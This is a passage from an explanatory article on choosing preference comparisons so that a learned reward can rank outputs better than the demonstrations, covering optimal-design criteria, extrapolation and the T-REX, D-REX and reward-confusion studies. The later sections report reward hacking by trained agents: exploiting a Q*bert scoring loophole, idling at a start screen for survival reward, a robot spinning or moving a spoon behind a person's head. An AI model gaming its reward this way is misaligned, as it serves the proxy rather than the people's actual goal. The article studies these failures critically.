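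The developer must already know roughly how the outputs rank to lay out such a path, so the well-connected graph is safer for a first round of labels on unfamiliar outputs. Shah and colleagues find that an expander, a sparse graph in which every group of outputs has many links to the rest, gives the same order of error as comparing every pair, and they recommend it for small budgets.

Their results show that worst-case error is also at least of order d³/n for a barbell graph, which has two groups with every possible comparison inside each group but only one pair linking them. Preference data would have this shape if people compared demonstrations with one another and model outputs with one another, but judged only one pair containing both. With five outputs in each group and labels split equally among the pairs, fewer than 5% of the labels would measure the difference between the groups.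 A D-optimal design restricted to the same pairs would give the linking pair 11% of the labels.

The criteria differ most when there are few pairs. Bailey and Cameron consider designs with as many pairs as outputs and equal information in each pair. The D-optimal graph is always a ring. The A-optimal graph is also a ring for up to eight outputs, but for nine or more it is a small loop of three or four outputs, with all the others attached to a single one of its members. At these larger sizes, ranking the designs by D gives essentially the opposite order from ranking them by A or E. The criteria tend to agree on the best designs when there are more pairs.

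### Pairs for main effects and pairs for interactions

When outputs vary in many features, there are too many pairs to compare them all, but the developer can use the features to learn from a selection of pairs. A factorial experiment builds the options from combinations of features. *On the Design of Paired Comparison Experiments with Application* (2019) gives the example of a 1976 study of coffee preferences, in which Bradley and El-Helbawy estimated the main effect of each feature (what it adds on average) and the interactions between two and three features (how the effect of one depends on the others).

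For example, suppose worked examples improve a correct answer but not a wrong one. The table compares rewards that work this way with rewards in which examples add the same amount to any answer.

| Answer | Reward without interaction | Reward with interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with examples | 1.5 | 2 |
| Correct, without examples | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong, with examples | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong, without examples | −1.5 | −1 |

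If people compare only answers that differ in both features, the two columns predict the same choices, because the top and bottom rows differ by 3 in both columns and the middle rows differ by 1 in both. To tell the columns apart, the developer needs people to compare answers that share a feature. For example, two correct answers, one with examples and one without, differ by 1 in the first column and by 2 in the second.

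In *Optimal Designs for Second-Order Interactions in Paired Comparison Experiments with Binary Attributes*, Nyarko and Schwabe (2018) work out the general rule for features with two levels. They assume that both options in every pair are equally likely to be chosen, and they spread the comparisons evenly over all pairs that differ in a given number of features. With four features, their formulas give the following relative amounts of information about each effect.

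| Features that differ | Main effects | Two-way interactions | Three-way interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Pairs that differ in every feature are best for estimating main effects, but they give no information about two-way interactions. A two-way interaction term is the product of two features coded as +1 or −1, and reversing both signs leaves the product unchanged. The best pairs for estimating two-way interactions differ in about half the features. Reversing all three signs in a three-way interaction term changes the product, so pairs that differ in every feature are again best for three-way interactions when there are four or more features.

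No single design is best for all these effects, so Nyarko and Schwabe use the D criterion as a compromise. Even this becomes harder to carry out as features are added, because there are many more effects to estimate. Ten features have 10 main effects, 45 two-way interactions and 120 three-way interactions, or 175 parameters in all. A developer confident that some features don't interact can leave those terms out, but if that belief is wrong, the reward model will misjudge unfamiliar combinations of features, which a better output may contain.

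### Outputs that are not on the list

All five criteria start from a list of either parameters or pairs. D, A and E measure precision across all the parameters, including those that don't affect the target contrast. G and V measure it only for the pairs the developer has listed. A possible output better than the best demonstration is not a parameter of a model with features, and it may not belong to any listed pair.

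In the earlier example, one pair differs by one unit of correctness and the other by one unit of polish. The D-optimal design splits the comparisons equally between them, and p(1 − p) xᵀM⁻¹x is 2 for both, the lowest maximum possible. For the pair that matters most to the developer, the new output (4,1) and the best demonstration (3,3), the same quantity is about 10, five times the maximum that G guarantees for the listed pairs. The difference is mostly due to the two units of polish that separate the new output from the demonstration.

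V is the easiest criterion to adapt because its list can include outputs that nobody has produced, as long as the developer can describe their features. If the list contains only the target contrast, V becomes c-optimality, which uses all the labels to estimate that one contrast.

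## Choosing comparisons to predict outputs outside the data

Choosing comparisons to estimate only the target contrast takes fewer labels than choosing them to estimate every parameter of the reward model. But if nobody can compare the new output yet, the estimate also depends on the reward model having the right form outside the data, and more labels can't correct a wrong form.

### Designing for one contrast

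Let c be the feature vector of the new output minus that of the best demonstration. As *Deriving the Variance-Minimizing Design for Standard Addition via c-Optimality* (2026) defines it, a c-optimal design minimizes

cᵀM⁻¹c

where M is the information matrix. As before, dividing by the number of comparisons n gives the variance. In the example, c is (4,1) − (3,3) = (1,−2).

Suppose that the new output doesn't exist yet, and that people can compare only adjacent demonstrations and the two weak outputs (1,0) and (0,1). The feature differences are (1,1) and (1,−1), so the target contrast is, as before, −0.5 times the gap between adjacent demonstrations plus 1.5 times the gap between the weak outputs. Under the true weights, the information p(1 − p) is 0.173 for a comparison of adjacent demonstrations and 0.218 for a comparison of the weak pair. If a share w of the comparisons goes to the demonstrations,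 the variance of the estimate is

[0.5² / (0.173w) + 1.5² / (0.218(1 − w))] / n

This is smallest when each pair's share is proportional to the size of its multiplier divided by the square root of its information:

- Adjacent demonstrations: 0.5 / √0.173 = 1.202
- Weak pair: 1.5 / √0.218 = 3.213

The two numbers add up to 4.415, so 27% of the comparisons go to the demonstrations and 73% to the weak pair. The variance is then 4.415² / n, or 19.49 / n.

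A common standard of evidence requires an estimate to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the true gap of 0.5 to equal 1.96 standard errors, the developer needs 19.49 × (1.96/0.5)² comparisons, or about 300. With the D-optimal even split, the variance is 2 × (0.25/0.173 + 2.25/0.218) / n, or 23.54 / n, so the developer needs about 362. If the new output exists and people can compare it directly with the best demonstration, the information per comparison is 0.235, so the variance is 4.26 / n and about 66 comparisons are enough.

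With these budgets, the estimate still has an even chance of falling below 1.96 standard errors, because estimates vary around the true gap. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the developer needs about 612 comparisons with the c-optimal split, 740 with the even split and 134 with direct comparison.

The c-optimal split saves only 17% of the labels here because the example has two parameters, and both affect the contrast. Suppose the reward also depended on eight other features, each with its own comparison pair, and the new output matched the best demonstration on all eight. A D-optimal design would divide the comparisons equally among the ten pairs and need about 1,809 in all. The c-optimal design would still need 300, but the developer would learn nothing about the other eight weights.

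### Elfving's construction

In 1952 Gustav Elfving found a way to read a c-optimal design off a drawing. Each pair appears in the drawing as two points, its feature difference multiplied by √(p(1 − p)) and the mirror image of that point through the origin, because the order of the two outputs is arbitrary. The smallest convex shape that contains all the points is called the Elfving set. A ray from the origin in the direction of c leaves this set at one point. Writing that point as a weighted average of the plotted points gives the share of comparisons for each pair.

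In the example, the adjacent demonstrations give the points ±(0.416, 0.416), and the weak pair gives ±(0.467, −0.467). The ray toward c = (1, −2) leaves the shape at (0.226, −0.453), which is 27% of (−0.416, −0.416) plus 73% of (0.467, −0.467). This exit point is 0.2265 times c, so the variance is again 1/0.2265² = 19.49, and a more distant exit point would mean a more precise estimate.

*A New Characterization of Elfving's Method for High Dimensional Computation* (2011) notes that a model with k parameters has a c-optimal design that uses at most k pairs. *A geometric characterization of c-optimal designs for heteroscedastic regression* (2009) shows that the construction gives a locally c-optimal design for models like Bradley-Terry, in which the information depends on the unknown parameters.

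The assumed weights have little effect on the split in this example. A developer who treated both pairs as toss-ups would split the comparisons 25% to 75% and need 301 comparisons instead of 300. The rival weights give the same 27% to 73% split as the true ones because they imply gaps of the same size between the compared outputs. However, they imply a different target contrast, −1.75. If they were correct, about 25 comparisons would be enough to put that contrast 1.96 standard errors from zero.

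The drawing also shows that a new pair improves the estimate only if one of its points lies beyond the edge where the ray leaves the shape. The table gives, for several choices of pairs, the number of comparisons at which the true gap equals 1.96 standard errors.

| Pairs that people can compare | Best split | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent demonstrations, and (1,0) with (0,1) | 27% and 73% | 300 |
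| (3,3) with (1,1), and (1,0) with (0,1) | 23% and 77% | 266 |
| Adjacent demonstrations, and (2,0) with (0,2) | 38% and 62% | 152 |
| (1,0) with (0,2) | All on this pair | 66 |
| (4,1) with (3,3) | All on this pair | 66 |

The last two pairs are equally informative because they have the same feature difference and the same reward gap. If the reward is linear, comparing two weak outputs with the right feature difference is as good as comparing the new output itself. The direct comparison has the advantage of not relying on linearity.

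### The price of a flexible reward

A developer who doubts that the reward is linear could fit a curve, but this makes predictions outside the data much less precise. In 1964, Hoel and Levine calculated the loss of precision for a simple case. An experimenter can measure a quantity at any setting between −1 and 1 and wants to predict its value outside that range, such as at 1.5. The quantity follows a polynomial of known degree d, and every measurement has the same error variance.

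Broniatowski and Celant (2018), in *Some overview on unbiased interpolation and extrapolation designs*, derive the best design in two steps. A polynomial of degree d is fixed by its values at d + 1 settings, so its value at 1.5 is a weighted sum of those values. For any given settings, the best share for each one is proportional to the size of its multiplier, as in the example with two pairs when both are equally informative. The variance is then the square of the sum of the multipliers' sizes, divided by n. The second step is to choose the settings that make this sum smallest. They are the Chebyshev points:

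cos(kπ/d), for k = 0, 1, …, d

These points include both ends of the range and are closer together near the ends. They are the same for every target setting outside the range, and only the share given to each point changes.

With these settings, the sum of the multipliers' sizes at 1.5 equals T_d(1.5), where T_d is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree d. This polynomial swings between −1 and 1 inside the range and rises steeply outside it. For a straight line, T₁(1.5) is 1.5 and the variance is 2.25 / n. For degree five,

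T₅(1.5) = 16 × 1.5⁵ − 20 × 1.5³ + 5 × 1.5 = 61.5

and the variance is 61.5² / n, or about 3,782 / n. The experimenter would need 1,681 times as many measurements to predict as precisely as with a straight line.

| Degree | Variance × n at 1.1 | At 1.5 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 12.25 | 49 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 81 | 676 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 552 | 9,409 |
| 5 | 21.6 | 3,782 | 131,044 |

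*Optimal Polynomial Prediction Measures and Extremal Polynomial Growth* (Bos, Levenberg and Ortega-Cerdà, 2021) proves a result that explains this growth. With the best design, the variance equals the square of the largest value that a polynomial of the given degree can reach at the target setting while staying between −1 and 1 inside the range. Adding such a polynomial to the true curve changes the measurements only slightly but can change the prediction enormously. More flexible curves allow larger changes in the prediction that are hard to detect from the data.

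Choosing where to measure improves a prediction outside the data much less than having a simpler curve would. Broniatowski and Celant give an example from Hoel and Levine in which an experimenter uses 52 measurements to predict the value of a cubic at 2. The best design takes 5, 12, 20 and 15 measurements at −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, and its prediction has a variance of 13. Splitting the measurements equally among four evenly spaced settings gives a variance of about 20. If the experimenter knew that the curve was a straight line, the best design would reduce the variance to 0.08.

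A design that is good inside the range may also be inefficient outside it. For a straight line, the design that minimizes the largest prediction variance between −1 and 1 puts half of the n measurements at each end. Its prediction variance at 1.5 is 3.25 / n. Hoel and Levine's design puts five sixths of the measurements at the end nearer 1.5, which reduces that variance to 2.25 / n.

The calculation carries over to comparisons with some changes. Suppose outputs differ in a single feature that runs from −1 to 1, every comparison is close to a toss-up, and the developer wants to estimate the difference in reward between a new output at 1.5 and the best existing one at 1. With n comparisons, the smallest possible variance of that estimate is (T_d(1.5) − 1)² / n, where T_d is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree d. This is 0.25 / n if the reward is a straight line and about 3,660 / n if it is a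 polynomial of degree five. A neural network can fit more complicated curves than either. Its architecture and training favor some curves over others, which probably keeps its predictions from varying this much, but those preferences don't come from people's judgments.

### When the assumed form is wrong

The best design for a straight line measures only at −1 and 1, so the data can't reveal a bend. Suppose the true curve is x + 0.5(x² − 1). It equals −1 and 1 at the two ends, just like the line x, so a straight line fitted there would predict 1.5 at the target setting of 1.5, while the true value is 2.125. More measurements at the same two settings would shrink the standard error without correcting the prediction.

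In *Robust designs for one-point extrapolation*, Wiens and Xu (2008) looked for designs that limit this kind of error. They let the true curve differ from the assumed one by a limited amount and minimized the worst mean squared error, which combines variance with squared bias. The table shows their results for a straight line extended to 1.5, with variance and bias weighted equally. The worst case also allows measurement errors to be larger at some settings than at others.

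| Design | Variance × n if the line is correct | Worst mean squared error × n if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Hoel and Levine's | 2.25 | Unbounded |
| Measurements spread evenly | 7.75 | 12.1 |
| Robust, ordinary least squares | 4.71 | 9.3 |
| Robust, weighted least squares | 5.68 | 7.3 |

The robust designs have at least twice the variance of Hoel and Levine's design when the line is correct, but they perform much better when it is wrong. The "unbounded" result is harsh partly because of how Wiens and Xu define a departure. They limit its average square over the whole range, which allows a tall, narrow spike where the experimenter measures. Any design with a finite number of settings is vulnerable to such spikes. They also compared designs of 20 measurements under a milder rule, which fixes the total squared departure at the measured settings. Their measure of bias was 1.28 for Hoel and Levine's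 design, 0.60 for evenly spaced settings and 0.48 for a robust design.

Robust designs roughly replace each of Hoel and Levine's settings with a band of settings around it. They place more measurements on the side nearer the target, especially when the target is close to the range. As the experimenter gives more weight to bias, the measurements become more evenly spread.

No arrangement of measurements inside the range can rule out a change that begins outside it. Wiens and Xu therefore have to assume a limit on how far the true curve departs from the fitted form at the target setting, and this limit adds to the worst-case error of every design.

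Engineers accept this risk when they test durable products. In one of Wiens and Xu's examples, engineers test electrical insulation at about 190°C to 260°C to predict how it will behave at 180°C, where it lasts longer. Shat and Schwabe (2021), in *Experimental Designs for Accelerated Degradation Tests Based on Linear Mixed Effects Models*, likewise assume that the model fitted under high stress also holds in normal use, which is typically outside the tested range. Engineers may have physical reasons to expect a particular curve, such as a known relation between temperature and aging, but a developer has no comparable law for how much people value correctness in answers more correct than any they have seen.

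In the example with two features, a developer can spread the comparisons over more pairs without losing precision if the reward is linear. Comparing (3,3) with (2,2) then gives the same information as comparing (2,2) with (1,1), and comparing (3,2) with (2,3) gives the same information as comparing (1,0) with (0,1). Using both pairs of each kind lets the developer check whether the gaps stay the same as quality rises. However, 300 comparisons are too few to check this well, even though they are enough to estimate the target contrast if linearity is assumed. To reach 1.96 standard errors, the two demonstration gaps would have to differ by about 1.04, and the other two by about 0.57, while the gaps themselves are only 1.25 and 0.75.

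### Measuring some options to choose among others

So far the developer has had a single new output in mind. With several possible outputs, the aim is to find the best one, though people may only be able to judge other outputs. Fiez, Jain and colleagues (2019) study this problem in *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits*. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks an option and observes a noisy result. In the transductive version, the options the learner can measure differ from the options it must choose among.

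In one of their examples, a bartender offers a customer tastes of affordable whiskeys to recommend an expensive one. In another, a laboratory tests compounds too unsafe for patients because the results help predict which safe compound works best. The weak pair in the two-feature example has the same role as the unsafe compounds.

Fiez and colleagues assume that each result is a linear function of known features plus random error. For each inferior option z, they divide the variance of its contrast with the best option z* by the square of the reward gap:

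(z* − z)ᵀM⁻¹(z* − z) / (r(z*) − r(z))²

The option with the largest ratio is the hardest to rule out, and the best design makes the largest ratio as small as possible. Fiez and colleagues prove that any method that succeeds with a chosen probability, whatever the true weights are, needs an average number of measurements at least equal to this minimized ratio times a factor that depends only on that probability.

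With one rival, this is c-optimality. In the example, the ratio for the new output and the best demonstration is 19.49 / 0.5², or about 78. A third option, (1,4), has a true reward of 2, which is 2.25 below the new output's. Under the 27% to 73% split, its ratio is only about 11. Adding this option doesn't change the best design, because comparisons that separate the new output from the best demonstration also easily separate the new output from (1,4).

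The developer can't calculate this design in advance because it depends on which option is best and by how much. For some problems, any design fixed beforehand needs more measurements than the ideal one by a factor that grows with the number of features. Fiez and colleagues therefore work in rounds. In each round, they use a design that estimates the differences between all the remaining options, then drop any option that is worse than another by more than a set margin, which they halve for the next round. They prove that the total number of measurements is within logarithmic factors of the minimum.

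These guarantees assume that the reward is linear and the list of options is complete. The developer must be able to describe the features of each possible output, and an excellent output missing from the list does not affect which measurements the method takes.

### Designing for the trained policy

Developers of language models rarely have such a list. They care about whatever the model will produce after training, and Han and colleagues base their design on that. The developer chooses how often to compare each pair in the pool of answers from the reference policy, then trains a policy on the labels with DPO. The best design gives the trained policy the highest value of the usual KL-penalized objective.

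The argument has three steps. The trained policy's shortfall in the objective equals β times its KL divergence from the best policy. When the two policies are close, this divergence is roughly quadratic in the error of the parameters, with a matrix I that measures how much each change in the parameters alters the policy's behavior. The design determines the size of those errors through a second matrix, Σ, the average of x xᵀ over the chosen pairs. Together these give a shortfall proportional to

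trace(I Σ⁻¹) / n

If the policy's logits, the scores from which it computes probabilities, are linear in the features, then I is the covariance of the feature vectors of the best policy's outputs. The trace is then half the average of xᵀΣ⁻¹x over pairs of outputs drawn independently from that policy for the same prompt. The criterion is therefore close to V-optimality with pairs sampled from that policy, and it weights each contrast by how often the policy would produce the two outputs.

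Han and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the shortfall. With enough labels, the DPO policy's shortfall is, with high probability, at most a constant times this trace divided by n. Averaged over a range of possible true parameters, no other method of estimating the parameters from the same labels can get the shortfall below a smaller constant times the average trace divided by n. Both bounds depend on the design and the number of labels in the same way, but their constants may differ greatly.

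Han and colleagues leave p(1 − p) out of the matrix Σ because they assume limits on the rewards that keep this factor above some minimum. This simplifies the calculation, but it gives a comparison that one output wins 99% of the time the same value as one with the same feature difference that each output wins half the time. The evenly matched comparison provides about 25 times as much information.

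The best policy is unknown before anyone labels the data, so the practical version calculates both matrices from the reference policy. Han and colleagues prove that this plug-in design comes within a constant factor of the best design. The factor depends on how far apart the two policies' parameters are, so the guarantee is most useful when training changes the parameters only modestly.

### How the trace design performed

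Han and colleagues first tested the plug-in design on artificial data with known rewards, once with separate parameters for each output and once with features. They compared it with the ideal design, uniform sampling of pairs, and a rule that favors outputs the reference policy often produces. The plug-in design did almost as well as the ideal one in both tests. Uniform sampling needed more labels, and the rule that favored common outputs did poorly. In the test without features, however, the true rewards varied little between outputs. This kept the best policy near the reference policy and made the plug-in design look better than it might elsewhere.

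For a test on IMDb film reviews, they fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a small language model from 2019, and used a sentiment classifier as the reward. In one experiment, the model generated two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers compared using the design to select 175 of the 1,000 pairs with taking the first 175. In another, the model generated eight answers to each of 175 prompts, and they compared using the design to select one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt with taking the first two answers. They repeated the first experiment 30 times and the second 80 times, with seven values of β between 0.05 and 5. In both, the trace design gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence from the reference policy than the alternative.

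The largest experiment used 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Han and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, another small model, on the preferred answers and used the result as the reference policy. To keep the calculation manageable, they reduced the model's internal representation of each answer to 128 features. They then trained policies on subsets chosen by the trace design or taken from the start of the dataset. Each policy answered 500 test prompts, and GPT-4.1 compared its answers with the ones people had preferred in the dataset. With budgets of 80,400 and 96,480 comparisons, policies trained on the designed subsets beat the preferred answers more often than policies trained on the start of the dataset did, at all three sampling temperatures.

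These results show that choosing informative pairs beats taking whichever pairs come first, even with real models that only roughly fit the theory. They don't show that the trace criterion beats other deliberate designs, such as D-optimal ones, because the language-model experiments didn't compare it with any. The last experiment comes closest to the problem of surpassing demonstrations, since the reference policy had learned from preferred answers of the same kind as those it was judged against. But the judge was another model, and beating a typical preferred answer is much easier than beating the best one.

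### Outputs the reference policy rarely produces

Both the candidates and the weights in the trace criterion come from the reference policy, which causes two separate problems for rare outputs.

The output may never enter the pool. If the reference policy produces a certain kind of answer 1% of the time, eight samples have only a 7.7% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, the developer needs 299 samples per prompt, or about 30,000 if the policy produces that kind of answer 0.01% of the time. Generating a few hundred answers per prompt may be practical, but generating tens of thousands for every prompt in a large dataset probably isn't. Even without the output, the pool can still determine the target contrast if other candidates differ in the right directions.

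The plug-in design may give suitable pairs few labels even when they are in the pool. In the earlier example, the reference policy produces each demonstration 33% of the time and the new output (4,1) 1% of the time. Suppose the pool again consists of pairs of adjacent demonstrations plus the weak pair, (1,0) and (0,1). The demonstrations vary only along (1,1), so almost all the variation in the reference policy's outputs is in that direction. The plug-in design therefore gives 85% of the comparisons to the demonstration pairs and 15% to the weak pair, almost the reverse of what the target contrast requires.

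For each policy, the table shows the trace criterion's split and how many comparisons that split needs for the target gap of 0.5 to equal 1.96 standard errors.

| Policy that supplies the weights | Probability of the new output | Adjacent demonstrations | Weak pair | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, if the new output is very rare | 0.01% | 98% | 2% | 8,800 |
| Reference policy in the example | 1% | 85% | 15% | 1,050 |
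| Best policy with β at 1 | 3.5% | 67% | 33% | 520 |
| Best policy with β at 0.1 | 82% | 25% | 75% | 300 |

With β at 0.1, the best policy produces almost nothing except the new output and the best demonstration, so the trace criterion reduces to estimating the contrast between them. The resulting design is as good as the c-optimal one. The criterion is therefore sound, and the problem is using the reference policy in place of the best one. With β at 1, the penalty keeps the new output rare even in the best policy, so misjudging it matters little and the plug-in design does less harm. The plug-in design is least suitable when the developer most hopes to improve on the demonstrations, because a large improvement requires a policy that behaves very differently from the reference.

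The theory guarantees little in such cases. Han and colleagues' upper bound on the loss includes a factor of 1/p², where p is a lower limit on the probability of any candidate answer. If some candidate has a probability of one in a thousand, this factor is at least a million. The true loss may be much smaller, but the bound is then too loose to be useful.

A developer could keep the trace criterion but consider every set of reward weights that seems plausible, computing the matrix I of the best policy for each set and then averaging the matrices. Suppose the true and rival weights in the example seem equally likely, and β is 0.1. Under the rival weights, the best policy nearly always produces (3,3), so its outputs hardly vary and its matrix adds almost nothing to the average. The averaged design is again 25% to 75%, even though the developer doesn't know which weights are right. This works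 only if the developer includes (4,1) among the possible outputs and can describe its features before anyone has produced it.

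## Learning from comparisons of outputs no better than the demonstrations

In the two-feature example, comparing two poor outputs can determine whether a better output deserves a higher score if the reward is linear. There is no such guarantee for a neural network, so researchers have to test whether rankings of mediocre outputs lead to better ones. Such rankings have produced better outputs for simulated robots, Atari games and language models. But some of the learned rewards failed badly, even when they predicted nearly every comparison correctly.

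### T-REX: rewards from ranked demonstrations

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX, short for Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation. It is old by the standards of the field and used small networks. But the researchers knew the true score of every game, so they could check the learned reward on play that was better than any demonstration. The method has four steps:

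1. Someone ranks a set of demonstrations from worst to best. For Atari there were 12 per game, which makes 66 pairs.
2. The program repeatedly picks two demonstrations and cuts a short stretch from each. It treats the stretch from the higher-ranked demonstration as the better one.
3. A network assigns a reward to every moment of play. The total over a stretch is its reward in the Bradley-Terry model, and training minimizes the logistic loss. Most games used 6,000 pairs of stretches.
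4. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the learned reward, with no further judgments.

Cutting the demonstrations into stretches turns a few rankings into many training examples, but it mislabels some of them because a good game can contain a bad stretch. For most of the Atari games, the researchers also chose pairs in which the stretch from the better demonstration started no earlier than the other one. This encourages the network to give higher rewards to later stages of a game, which suits games where players make steady progress.

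The demonstrations came from partly trained game-playing programs. In the main experiment, the researchers ranked the demonstrations by true score but hid the score and remaining lives from the network. In another, six crowdworkers watched each pair of demonstrations and picked the better one, and the researchers kept the majority choice.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by true score | T-REX, ranked by crowdworkers |
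|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games with rankings by true score, and in five with the crowdworkers' rankings. The workers' majority choices matched the true scores 88% of the time in Breakout but only 59% in Enduro, where the resulting policy scored almost nothing. All these figures come from the best of three training runs, and a developer who didn't know the true score couldn't tell which run that was.

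Brown and colleagues also compared the learned reward with the true score on play far better than the demonstrations, which directly tests whether a reward model can recognize better outputs. The two agreed well in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, but less well in Pong, Q*bert and Hero. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games that neither side clearly won. In Q*bert, the policy found a way to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown, so its huge score there is not evidence that the learned reward was accurate.

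The robot results were also mixed. Each robot had to move forward as fast as possible, and the researchers repeated each task with increasingly good sets of demonstrations. With the best set for Hopper, a one-legged robot, T-REX traveled 15.8 units, compared with 8.0 for the best demonstration and 15.9 for a policy trained on the true reward. With the best set for HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot, T-REX traveled 143 units, compared with 90 for the best demonstration and 199 for the policy trained on the true reward. For Ant, a four-legged robot, T-REX beat the poorer set of demonstrations, but with the better set it traveled only 7 units, while the best demonstration traveled 55.

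Results were similar when the researchers used demonstrations by human novices, ranked by game score. T-REX beat the best novice in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It scored 551 in Ms Pacman, where the best novice scored 1,360, and 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600. Like Hero, these last two games involve mazes and several competing goals.

### D-REX: rankings from added noise

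Later in 2019, Brown and colleagues removed the need for anyone to rank the demonstrations. Their method, D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), trains a clone to imitate the demonstrator, then makes the clone act at random some of the time. For Atari, they used five noise levels, from 2% to 100% random actions, and recorded 20 games at each. D-REX ranks games with less noise above those with more, then applies T-REX.

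The ranking relies on noise making play worse. Suppose the clone picks the best action with probability β and there are many possible actions. If it acts at random a share ε of the time, the share of actions that are not the best is about

1 − β(1 − ε)

When β is 0.6, this rises from 40% without noise to 70% when half the actions are random. The formula doesn't account for one mistake leading to others, but scores fell fairly steadily as the researchers added noise in their tests.

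D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. It scored 973 in HalfCheetah, where the best demonstration scored 188, and 801 in Seaquest, where the best demonstration scored 720. It did worse only in Pong, scoring −9.5 against the best demonstration's 14. In Q*bert, it exploited a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points.

The Atari results may be weaker evidence of learning from rankings than they appear. In a control experiment, the researchers trained a policy with a reward of 1 for every time step, which contains no information from any ranking. This policy beat D-REX's best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, because surviving longer brings more points. It also scored above T-REX's best demonstration in five of the seven games tested. The constant reward was useless in Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can survive indefinitely by doing nothing, so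 the success of T-REX and D-REX in those two games is stronger evidence that the network learned something about good play from the rankings.

D-REX sometimes learned to reward mere survival. Some policies sat at the start screen, collecting a small reward at every step. The researchers fixed this by adding four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them below everything else. People had to supply this comparison because the noise levels had not produced it.

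### A sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator

In symbols, the sufficient condition that Brown and colleagues proved for beating the average demonstration is

J(best policy) − J(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2ε_max / (1 − γ)

J is the expected total of the true rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features, scaled so that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1.

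- The left side is the room for improvement. If the demonstrations are already close to the best possible, there is little to gain.
- ε_Φ is the difference in behavior between the trained policy and the best one. It equals the largest gap, over all features, between the discounted totals that the two policies accumulate.
- ε_max is the largest error of the learned reward, in either direction.

The proof bounds how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. Differences between the two policies' features contribute at most ε_Φ, because the weights add up to at most 1. At worst, the learned reward is ε_max too low at every step of the best policy and ε_max too high at every step of the trained one. These errors add 2ε_max / (1 − γ) when discounted over all future steps. If the total is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the demonstrations, the trained policy beats the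 demonstrations.

Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so that no policy can total more than 100. The best policy totals 90 and the demonstrations average 50, a gap of 40. The multiplier on ε_max is again 200, so even if the trained policy's features matched those of the best policy exactly, the learned reward would have to be within 0.2 of the truth in every situation. If ε_Φ were 20, the limit would be 0.1.

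The same proof applies to the best demonstration if its total replaces the average. If that total is 80, the gap shrinks to 10 and the allowed error shrinks to 0.05, even when ε_Φ is zero. The better the demonstrations, the more accurate the learned reward must be to guarantee an improvement on them.

A developer can't check this condition in advance. Computing the left side requires the value of the best policy under the true reward, and computing ε_Φ requires knowing how that policy behaves. To find ε_max, the developer would need the true reward in every situation, in which case they could train on it directly. The condition is also stricter than necessary. For example, it counts a constant error in the reward, even though adding the same amount to every step's reward doesn't change how policies rank here. A method can therefore work when the condition fails, as T-REX may have done in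 Q*bert.

### Features that merely accompany success

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) later showed, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, how a learned reward can be wrong in exactly the situations that optimization leads to. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks. They produced recordings of varying quality by adding noise to an expert policy, as D-REX does with a cloned policy, and used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs. The table compares policies trained on the learned reward with those trained on the true reward.

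| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards gave higher scores to the failed policies trained on them than to successful policies. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun, and the learned reward gave this behavior 45 points, compared with 3 for reaching the target. The failures therefore came from the learned rewards, not from the reinforcement learning.

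In the feeding task, nearly all the recordings showed the spoon approaching from the front. Let d be the spoon's position in centimeters in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The true reward falls with distance from the mouth, like −|d|, but the learned reward behaved more like −d. These functions are equal at 3, 2 and 1 centimeters in front of the mouth, so comparisons of those positions can't distinguish them. At 5 centimeters behind the mouth, −|d| is −5 but −d is +5, so the robot learned to move the spoon behind the person's head.

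Held-out comparisons did not expose the error because they came from the same kinds of recording as the training data. Tien and colleagues found that higher accuracy on these comparisons sometimes accompanied a worse policy. In the reaching task, they improved results greatly by removing features that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint speeds, but this requires knowing which features are irrelevant.

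*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls learning a reward from something that merely accompanies success "reward confusion". It mentions a related failure in the game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right, so a program may learn to run right instead of getting the coin. In the two-feature example, a reward model could learn to reward polish in a similar way, since crediting polish alone would rank the demonstrations perfectly.

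### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) applied learning from mediocre outputs to language models in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They propose that a model can improve by learning to prefer one weak answer to an even weaker one, although imitating the better of the two would not help it. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two answers. Most of their experiments used DPO, which does not train a separate reward model.

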